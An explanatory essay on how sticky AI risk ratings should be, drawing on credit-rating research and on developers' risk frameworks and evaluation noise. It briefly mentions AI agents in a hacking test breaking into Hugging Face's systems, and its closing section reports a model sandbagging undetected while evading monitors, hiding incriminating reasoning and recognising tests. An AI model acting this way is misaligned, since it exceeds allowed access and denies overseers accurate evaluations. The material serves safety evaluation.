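# How quickly AI risk ratings should change when new models appear

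## What AI risk levels are and what it means for one to be sticky

An AI risk level is a category that a developer or outside evaluator assigns to an AI model to describe how dangerous it could be. Developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They compare the results with their published thresholds and assign a level, which determines what safeguards the model needs and whether the company may release it. Because new models keep arriving and test results are noisy, anyone who assigns levels has to decide how readily to change them. If they change a level after every result, they may soon have to reverse it, along with the safeguards and policies that depend on it, but if they wait for certainty, they may raise it only after the danger has arrived.

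OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The safety document that accompanied it, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives results for four tests of whether the model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory biology. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI based on the performance of human experts. Astra declined to answer many questions on safety grounds, so OpenAI also calculated a cautious upper estimate that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

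| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the plain scores, the tests split two against two. Counting refusals as successes makes it three to one, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that recent models do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative. The tests clearly disagree, since every gap is at least eight points. OpenAI decided that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", the lower of its two danger levels, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion. If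 a successor scored 78% on the tacit-knowledge test with refusals counted as successes, and matched Astra on everything else, the count would return to two against two, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that was a reason to remove safeguards.

### How three developers define their levels

A test threshold is only a stand-in for a capability threshold, which describes in writing something a model could do, or help a person do, that would add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each field has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm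 and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology, High means giving real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. Critical covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

People decide a model's risk level, using test scores as evidence. OpenAI staff put every covered model through automated tests and write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, and can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. Company leadership makes the final decision. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Each field is rated separately, so one model can hold several levels at once. Astra, for example,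 is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Levels below High no longer have names, because OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 after they had played no part in how it ran the system.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around critical capability levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody mitigates it. The company runs early-warning tests and, when a model reaches a critical level, reviews a safety case before any external launch. A safety case is a detailed argument that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level. Large-scale internal use can also require this review if the model could greatly accelerate AI research. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds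 in some fields, called tracked capability levels, to identify less extreme risks earlier.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved furthest from a ladder of risk levels. Its first policy, in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, numbered tiers that tied a degree of capability to a list of required safeguards. The researchers Williams and Freund, writing for the institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, recount the company's reasoning that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause in development, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. In February 2026 the company stopped specifying the higher tiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains capability thresholds, but the main product is now a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company argues in prose how much risk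 remains and sums it up in words such as "very low" or "low". The phrase "AI Safety Level" now mainly refers to the protections already in place.

These systems rate slightly different things. OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's critical levels describe what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic's judgement describes the risk that remains with safeguards working, so it can fall even as capability increases, and it can rise if a safeguard fails, even when the model hasn't changed. A reason for keeping one kind of level steady may not apply to the other.

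### The parallel with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies have faced the same choice for decades. A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower, usually a company or a government, is to repay its debts in full and on time. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, the best borrowers get AAA and those that have defaulted get D. Investors and regulators base decisions and rules on these ratings. Many funds, for example, may hold only "investment grade" bonds (BBB− or better), so a downgrade below that level can force them to sell. A downgrade that is reversed six months later causes a lot of needless disruption, so agencies try not to adjust ratings for changes they expect to be temporary.

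The top credit rating indicates safety, whereas the top AI risk level indicates danger, so raising an AI level corresponds to downgrading a borrower. Both changes mean higher risk and tend to bring restrictions.

A developer makes a late raise when it raises the level after the danger that level describes is already present, and a false raise when it raises the level although the danger is absent. Late raises look worse on OpenAI's own criteria, because OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and correcting the level afterwards does not help the people already hurt. False raises also do harm, though it is more diffuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the company's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A false raise is also hard to expose, because when a model has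 strong safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or there may have been nothing to guard against.

A reversal, in which a developer changes a risk level and soon undoes the change, causes harm of its own. Suppose a company raises a level in spring, lowers it after a retest in summer and raises it again in autumn. Even if two of the three decisions were right, its engineers have had to build a set of controls, remove it and build it again. Its customers have lost access, regained it and lost it again. Officials who wrote rules around the first announcement have reason to ignore the third. Repeated reversals like these are known as whipsaw.

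A sticky level changes only when the evidence has moved far enough, or for long enough, to make a reversal unlikely. This helps when a model is near a threshold. If its true ability is exactly at the threshold and test error is equally likely to raise or lower its score, half of all tests will put it above. A level that followed each independent test would then change at every second retest on average, even if the model stayed the same. A sticky level avoids most of these changes, but it also responds later when the model's ability really has crossed the threshold. How much harm that delay does depends on what is being rated.

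### Where AI models differ from borrowers

A credit rating agency reviews the same company each year, with the same debts and a somewhat different balance sheet, so keeping the rating steady means waiting to see how the company's condition develops. Testers may likewise get more out of an old AI model with better tools, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. But the next model comes from a new training run and may have abilities the old one lacked, so stickiness in AI risk levels mostly means carrying a judgement over from one model to the next.

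Developers already do this, sometimes explicitly. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is below High, versions the company fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. That seems sensible for a compressed copy, but much less obviously so for a new generation, which may be similar to its predecessor in one field and different in another.

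Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in biology but much better in cybersecurity. On a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, OpenAI measured 0.528 for Astra and 0.529 for Sol, where 1 is a perfect ranking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found Astra ahead of Sol on some biology tests and behind on others. OpenAI also gave both models 22 challenges in breaking software of the kind it uses in its own systems, and Astra solved ten while Sol solved one. Sol's cybersecurity level was High. Carrying High over to Astra would have been about right in biology, but in cybersecurity it would have meant raising the level too late.

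The other difference is that credit quality partly rises and falls with the business cycle. A manufacturer that looks weak in a recession may recover when its customers do, so an agency that waits will sometimes find that a downgrade is no longer warranted. Frontier capability, meaning what the most advanced models can do, has instead trended upward. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. By February 2026 it had released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, it designated Astra as Critical.

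Waiting to raise a level makes less sense when scores follow a trend than when they follow a cycle. A developer that keeps a level low in the hope that a high score is temporary will probably see the next model score even higher. A low score after a high one is more likely to reflect a quirk of the test than a real loss of ability. This is a reason to be slower to lower a level than to raise it, which copying credit-rating practice directly would not achieve.

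The argument has limits. The trend describes the frontier as a whole, and a small model, or one whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data, can fall well below it. Risk also may not follow the same trend as capability, because better safeguards can lower the remaining risk, which is what Anthropic's reports try to judge.

### Four things that can move at different speeds

Asking whether "the rating" should change quickly or slowly treats four things as one: the evidence a developer publishes, the level itself, the safeguards, and the definition of the level. In Astra's cybersecurity assessment, these changed at different speeds.

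OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra before it rated the model Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, a view it had reached only the night before. The same announcement described stricter isolation for Astra and monitoring of all its work as an agent, and said OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's framework allows for this, since work on safeguards begins once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI assigned the Critical level on September 1, after more tests and after experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system. If OpenAI had waited for that rating before tightening safeguards, Astra would have spent another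 25 days in development under the older controls.

Anthropic publishes test results with each new model, but it normally waits until the next Risk Report to give its overall judgement of risk.

The definition of Critical stayed the same throughout, and OpenAI judged Astra in September 2026 against essentially the wording it had published in April 2025. A fixed baseline helps keep such a definition stable. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were whatever is available today, each model's added help would shrink as its rivals improved, and its risk level could fall even though its abilities hadn't changed.

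The definitions of risk levels do change, however. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun revising its safety framework while Astra was under assessment. In that breach, AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and four of them altered at least one capability threshold. Anyone comparing a level from January with one from August has to check whether the model or the scale changed.

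## How credit-rating agencies keep ratings stable, and what it costs

Credit-rating agencies change a company's rating much less often than its finances change. *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) found that S&P changed 5.6% of its corporate ratings in an average quarter between 1981 and 2001. Altman and Rijken also calculated ratings that tracked only each company's risk of defaulting within a year, and about 40% of those changed each quarter.

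Agencies keep ratings stable by rating "through the cycle", which means ignoring temporary changes in a company's condition and adjusting cautiously to lasting ones. A point-in-time rating, by contrast, is the best current estimate of risk and changes whenever that estimate does.

To see how much filtering and caution each contribute, Altman and Rijken built several statistical models from the same six facts about a company, including its size, its retained earnings (profits kept in the business) and the market value of its shares relative to its debts. One model predicted default within a year, and another predicted the rating S&P would give. Every quarter they ranked the companies by each model's score and assigned grades in the same proportions as S&P, which put all the ratings on one scale.

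### Filtering out temporary changes

The same facts had different weights in the two models. In the one-year default model, the market value of shares relative to debts carried 41% of the weight and retained earnings less than 1%. In the model of S&P's ratings, the figures were 20% and 25%. Share prices swing with the market, while retained earnings build up slowly over a company's history. S&P's weights were closest to those of a model that Altman and Rijken fitted only to defaults more than five years away, which suggests that S&P was looking past the next few years.

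Stable ratings could mean that agencies "look through the cycle", telling temporary changes from lasting ones, or only that they review ratings infrequently. Löffler's *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?* tested this using default probabilities calculated from share prices. If the market is temporarily too worried about a company and the agency knows it, the rating should stay good and the market's estimate of default risk should later fall. Ratings did help predict such changes, up to three years ahead. Ratings may be partly self-fulfilling because some companies adjust their debts to keep them, but Löffler calculated that this could explain well under half of the effect.

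Filtering out temporary changes therefore works to some extent for companies, but an AI developer has few such changes to filter out because the trend in frontier AI is upward.

### Changing the rating cautiously

Filtering alone leaves ratings fairly unstable. When Altman and Rijken kept S&P's long-term view but updated every rating in full each quarter, 27% of ratings still changed per quarter. The rest of the stability comes from how agencies respond to changes they consider lasting.

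Agencies do not publish this policy, so Altman and Rijken inferred it by trying rules until their model's ratings moved like S&P's. In the best match, the agency leaves a rating alone until it differs from the company's long-term credit quality by at least 1.8 notches. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB−. The agency then closes only about 70% of the gap for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade.

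Suppose a company's credit quality falls two notches below its rating. The agency lowers the rating by 1.4 notches (on average, since real ratings move in whole notches), which leaves a gap of 0.6. A further fall of 1.2 notches would widen the gap to 1.8 and trigger another downgrade, whereas an upgrade would need a rise of 2.4. One downgrade therefore makes another more likely than a reversal, even if the company's credit quality is equally likely to rise or fall. Economists call this pattern drift. In the two years after S&P changed a rating, it moved the rating by about another 0.3 notches in the same direction on average. The point-in-time ratings had no drift. After a change, they tended to reverse slightly in the next quarter, probably because of seasonal patterns in company accounts, and then moved at random.

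Drift makes an agency's next move partly predictable, which means that the published rating leaves out something the agency could already have included.

Altman and Rijken's papers give different estimates of how much stability the whole method adds. *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (2005) reports that it makes a rating change 3.5 times less likely, with filtering and caution contributing equally. Their working paper from the same year gives a factor of 7.4, with caution contributing a factor of about 5 and filtering a factor of 1.5. *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004) also finds that caution matters more. The exact split depends on the benchmark statistical model, but none of these papers finds that filtering contributes more than caution.

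An AI developer could copy only part of this caution. Credit-rating agencies have more than a dozen grades, so they can move a company's rating part of the way and wait. OpenAI has only two named levels, so it can't move a model 70% of the way from one to the other.

### Waiting until a reversal is unlikely

Moody's says it changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon afterwards. Löffler (2002) modelled this policy formally in *Avoiding the rating bounce*. In the model, each company's credit quality is a number that changes every month by a random, normally distributed amount. Credit quality has no temporary cycle to filter out, so any stability in the ratings must come from the rule for changing them. The rating scale divides credit quality into 17 grades.

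If the agency simply follows credit quality, it often reverses its rating changes. Small movements are more common than large ones, so a company that has just crossed a boundary between grades is usually only slightly past it. A company exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of being back on the old side a year later and about an 18% chance of having moved past the new grade into the next one.

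To avoid this, the agency chooses the highest chance of reversal it will accept, *p*, over some period of *m* years. Löffler measures credit quality in units of its standard deviation over one year. If a company is a distance *d* past the boundary, the chance that it will be back on the old side after *m* years is Φ(−*d*/√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The agency changes the rating only when this chance is below *p*, so the company must pass the boundary by at least

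*d* = −Φ⁻¹(*p*) × √*m*.

If the agency accepts a 20% chance of reversal over one year, *d* is 0.842. Each grade is only 0.908 wide, so a company has to move almost all the way through the next grade before the agency assigns it that grade. This makes rating changes rare and late. It also produces drift, because a company that has just been downgraded needs to fall only another 0.908 for a second downgrade but would have to rise 1.684 for an upgrade.

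Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories of a company for each version of the rule. The company starts in the middle of the BB grade, with a 0.94% chance of defaulting within a year. An agency that followed credit quality exactly would downgrade it when that chance rose above about 1.14%.

| Rule | Ratings unchanged after a year | Same-direction changes per reversal | Median default probability a month before the first downgrade |
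|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every change | 35% | 0.39 | 1.04% |
| Accept a 30% chance of reversal within six months | 43% | 1.15 | 1.21% |
| Accept a 20% chance within six months | 55% | 1.71 | 1.30% |
| Accept a 10% chance within six months | 73% | 2.45 | 1.76% |
| Accept a 10% chance within a year | 87% | 4.01 | 2.41% |
| Follow credit quality, but check only twice a year | not given | 0.80 | 1.16% |

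Under the strictest rule, the typical company's default risk has more than doubled by the time the agency downgrades it. Even if the agency accepts a 20% chance of reversal within six months, it still rates the company BB when the company's default risk has almost reached 1.33%, the typical level for the next grade down.

An agency that checks a company every month but holds back rating changes under the reversal rule can publish less up-to-date ratings than one that checks every six months and follows the evidence. Löffler tested nine versions of the rule. In eight, the default risk before a downgrade was higher than under twice-yearly checks, and in the ninth the two were level.

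Infrequent checking also fails to reproduce the drift in real ratings. An earlier study by Altman and Kao found an average of about 1.75 same-direction changes for each reversal among bonds issued between 1970 and 1985, which fits the middle of the table. Löffler takes this as evidence that agencies are deliberately cautious, but doesn't rule out that they are also slow to process information. One remedy in the paper is for agencies to publish how far a company must pass a boundary before they change its rating, so that users at least know how out of date a rating might be.

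The rule's effect depends on how credit quality moves. In another simulation, Löffler made credit quality drift back towards its starting point, as it might over a business cycle. Reversals then became more likely, so the agency waited longer, and the default risk before a downgrade rose from 1.30% to 1.60%.

If danger is trending upward, a rater should raise risk levels sooner and lower them later. Suppose a risk rises each year by an average of one standard deviation of its random movement. Once it reaches a threshold, it has only a 16% chance of being below that threshold a year later. A rater that accepts a 20% chance of reversal should therefore raise the level immediately. Before lowering it, the rater should wait until the risk is 1.842 standard deviations below the threshold, more than twice the margin needed without the trend. AI developers could therefore follow Moody's principle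 of avoiding rating changes that are likely to be reversed, without delaying increases in the risk level, provided they include the trend when they estimate the chance of reversal.

### What stability costs in accuracy

Altman and Rijken found that, compared with ratings that tracked one-year default risk, S&P's downgrades came an average of 0.56 years late (nearly seven months) and its upgrades 0.79 years late (more than nine months). AI risk ratings should also respond faster to rising risk than to falling risk, but S&P's downgrades were only slightly faster than its upgrades, by less than three months.

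To measure accuracy, economists rank companies by risk and check how many of those that later default were ranked among the riskiest. The resulting accuracy ratio is 0% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one. For defaults within one year, filtering out temporary changes lowered S&P's ratio by about four percentage points, and adjusting ratings cautiously lowered it by another four. S&P's analysts had information that the statistical models did not use, which raised the ratio by two points and left S&P six points below the models.

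Over six years, filtering and caution together subtracted only 2.5 points, while the analysts' extra knowledge added 3.5. This put S&P about one point ahead, which is within the margin of error. Someone who holds a bond for six years may reasonably accept this trade-off. An AI developer usually replaces its best model much sooner than that, so it would experience the short-term loss but little of the long-term benefit.

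Altman and Rijken got the best results by combining the two kinds of rating, because each contained information the other lacked. Over three years, S&P's ratings and the one-year model's ratings both scored 73.0%, while a mixture of agency ratings and a similar statistical model scored 75.9%. An AI developer could likewise keep its formal level fairly steady and publish new test results alongside it, so that readers can see when the results no longer match the level.

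In *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, Cantor and Mann (2006) of Moody's compared the agency's ratings of 2,820 companies from 1999 to 2005 with ratings calculated from share prices and debts. Over one year, the market-based ratings had an accuracy ratio of 84.6%, but only 13.7% of them stayed the same. Moody's ratings had an accuracy ratio of slightly over 80%, and slightly over 78% of them stayed the same. The market-based ratings changed 18 times as often as Moody's.

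Cantor and Mann then made the market-based ratings change less often. To match the stability of Moody's ratings, they had to ignore every gap smaller than five notches, and at that threshold Moody's ratings were slightly more accurate. Altman and Rijken's threshold for changing a rating was only 1.8 notches, but their model relied partly on company accounts and moved less than share prices do. A rater that uses more volatile evidence needs a wider margin to keep its ratings equally stable.

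They also found that, for the same accuracy, ratings were more stable under a rule that required a large gap before a change than under one that required a gap to last several months. AI developers should be careful about copying this result. Share prices reflect news quickly, so a gap that has lasted three months may mean little more than a new one of the same size. But an AI test score can be wrong because of a fault in the test, and repeating the test may reveal that.

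Cantor and Mann concluded that their own employer's policy needed no change. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, 2013), an International Monetary Fund working paper, was less favourable. It found that through-the-cycle ratings start out more stable but predict defaults less well, and that delaying changes can lead agencies to make large ones suddenly. Testing companies against a harsher hypothetical crisis solved only about half of this problem.

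A second paper by Kiff and Kisser, *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (2018), later reached a different result. It examined a large set of ratings that banks had produced for their own use, also on a through-the-cycle basis, and found no evidence that stability reduced accuracy, either over time or across types of asset. One possible reason is that banks know a lot about the companies they lend to, and this knowledge makes up for slower ratings, as it did for S&P over longer periods. The result doesn't show that waiting is harmless, but it suggests that waiting does less harm when the rater has better information.

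Some of the agencies' lateness may have causes other than the effort to keep ratings stable. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's, which charges the companies it rates, with Rapid Ratings, which charges its subscribers. Moody's ratings were less volatile but slower to identify default risk, and they still lagged after the researchers adjusted for Moody's preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies more accurately.

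Ratings paid for by investors are not always better, though. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, was less accurate than S&P and about as accurate as Fitch or better. It also found that Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. Investor-paid agencies' lead in speed may also have narrowed. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2019) found that their ratings had led those of the traditional agencies, but that after US reforms began in 2002, each group's rating changes helped predict the other's.

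Ratings also stay stable because agencies mainly rank borrowers against one another, so the ranking can stay the same even if a recession makes every company riskier. According to *Sovereign credit ratings*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, this stability is one reason agencies prefer relative ratings. AI developers lack this source of stability. OpenAI's risk levels, for example, are absolute, so if every frontier model gains a dangerous ability, all their ratings should rise.

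### Who wants stable ratings

The agencies defend stable ratings mainly on the grounds that people act on ratings in ways that are hard to undo. Cantor and Mann point out that a fund forced to sell a bond after a downgrade may have to pay to buy it back if the rating recovers. Some loan contracts also require the borrower to provide better terms or more collateral after a downgrade, which can force a company to shrink or, in extreme cases, default. A mistaken downgrade can therefore help cause the default it predicts. Raising an AI model's risk level does not make the model more dangerous, so developers have one less reason than rating agencies to delay raising it.

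In January 2002, soon after the energy company Enron collapsed, Moody's proposed making large downgrades at once instead of in steps, and finishing reviews in weeks instead of months. It dropped the plan after more than 35 meetings with investors, companies, regulators and others, saying that these groups wanted stable ratings.

Altman and Rijken report, however, that in a 1998 survey by Ellis, 70% of investors said ratings should reflect recent changes in default risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. The Association for Financial Professionals ran a survey in the same year as Moody's consultation and also found investors dissatisfied with how slowly ratings changed, though 83% said ratings were accurate most of the time.

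The disagreement may arise partly because Moody's consulted both investors and the companies it rates, which have an obvious reason to prefer slow downgrades. Investors can also want different things. Someone deciding whether to buy a bond wants the latest information, while someone writing rules for a fund manager wants a rating that won't force needless trades.

The demand for stable ratings depends partly on the rules attached to them. *Sovereign credit ratings* connects this demand to regulations that can force investors to sell after a downgrade. If those rules were less strict, investors might accept more frequent changes. AI developers can choose how strict their own rules are, because they decide which safeguards each risk level requires.

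### What happened to Moody's share price

Agencies also worry about their reputations. Altman and Rijken sum up the attitude as "better to be late and right, than fast and wrong". Löffler's (2011) *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?* uses Moody's daily share price from 1998 to 2010 to test whether the company's shareholders agree.

Moody's shares fell by an average of 0.41%, after allowing for the wider market, on days when it reversed a rating change from the previous three months. There were 90 such days, and the losses add up to about 31% of the company's value, though the reversals may not have caused them. The falls came mainly on 26 days when Moody's reversed the rating of a country or a very large company, or made several reversals at once. On those days the average fall was 1.1%. Moody's share price moves too much from week to week to show whether these losses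 lasted.

Löffler also looked at 42 days on which a company defaulted within six months of having an investment-grade rating from Moody's. These look like much more serious failures, because investors had relied on a rating that meant the company was fairly safe. Yet before the financial crisis began in 2007, Moody's shares showed no detectable reaction to them. The shares fell on such days during the crisis, but on nearly all of those days the company that defaulted was a financial firm, so shareholders may have been worried about losing customers rather than about the quality of the ratings.

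Skill alone does not seem to explain why Moody's so rarely reversed its rating changes. Löffler tested this with a hypothetical rating system that had perfect foresight, using each company's future default risk as well as its past to work out the long-term trend. In that system, between 2.7% and 3.8% of rating changes reversed another change from the previous three months, compared with less than 1% at Moody's.

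The cost of trading doesn't seem to explain why shareholders disliked reversals so much. If it did, reversals that moved a company between letter grades should have hurt Moody's more, since many investment rules use those grades, but Löffler found no significant difference. People may instead misjudge reversed ratings the way they misjudge weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, many people say the forecast was wrong. Another possibility is that fund managers, who are among the main users of ratings, benefit from generous ones, because these let them buy higher-paying bonds without breaking their rules. They would then have little reason to punish Moody's when a highly rated company defaulted.

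AI developers face similar incentives. If a company raises a risk level in March and lowers it in May, everyone can see the reversal, even if both decisions fitted the evidence at the time. If it raises the level too late, outsiders may never find out unless someone is harmed. The cost of the safeguards that a higher level requires already discourages developers from declaring one, and regulators and journalists who treat every reversal as a failure give them another reason to wait.

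## Why measurements of AI models are noisy, and which way they err

Waiting before changing a risk level is useful only if the extra time improves the measurement, which depends on the kind of error. Random error varies from one test to the next. A model may guess a few answers correctly, or a test may happen to contain questions that suit it, but over many tests these errors roughly cancel out. Bias shifts every result in the same direction, so averaging more results doesn't reduce it.

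Suppose a developer's threshold is a score of 40%. A model could score 45% with good tools, but the developer tests it with poor ones, which lower its average score to 35%. If each test also has a random error of up to ten points either way, a single test leaves the developer unsure whether the model is over the threshold. Averaging nine independent tests cuts the random error to about three points but doesn't correct for the poor tools, so the developer becomes wrongly confident that the model is below the threshold.

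### Random error in small tests

Testers usually express random error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the score. A model that gets half of 100 questions right has an interval of about 40% to 60%. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many questions.

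Some tests of dangerous abilities are much smaller. Of OpenAI's 22 challenges in breaking software, GPT-6 Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. A formula better suited to small samples gives intervals of roughly 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol. The intervals don't overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. But if a third model solved 13, this test alone couldn't show whether it was better than Astra.

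### METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model usually works several times faster.

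METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its tasks and runs at random, refits the curve each time, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the estimates of *h*.

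METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so there are few results at that length to base the estimate on. METR added the model to its public page in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

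An interval this wide makes it hard to distinguish one model from the next. METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours that contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the intervals suggest, as METR (2026) explained in January, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. METR still saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

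Running the same tasks again removes only part of the random error. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would measure the success rate on the mixed third more precisely, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty.

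The choice of tasks can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new set also had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, which made estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

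### How the test setup changes a score

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the test and controls which tools and memory it has. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, the figure listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

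ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference, using results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. Scores also varied much more with the amount of reasoning allowed under the standard harness. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did twice as well with reasoning off as with reasoning set to low. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

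ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score because they have different uses. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, which is useful for ranking models. The adapted harness is a better guide to what a model can do, which matters more for a risk level because anyone trying to misuse a model can choose whatever setup works best. In this case the better setup was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

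Switching harnesses between models can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard harness. That is still a very large gain, but a rater who didn't check the harnesses would overstate it by 37 points.

### Errors that make a model look safer

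If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, its score will be too low. This is called weak elicitation, and it can happen without anyone noticing. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fairest way to compare developers.

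OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate that score, because it made a new product look weak. Developers have less reason to question a low score on a test of dangerous ability, so they are less likely to check for weak elicitation in the tests that determine risk levels.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to do so while evading its monitors. This isn't evidence that Astra tends to sandbag without instructions, and OpenAI also found it less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But the result does make reviewing a model's written reasoning, one of the main checks for sandbagging, less reliable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR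 conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. A study in METR's *Notes* covered 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake. A model that behaved well only when it recognised an alignment test would look safer than it was. This matters most for ratings like Anthropic's, which depend partly on how a model is likely to behave.

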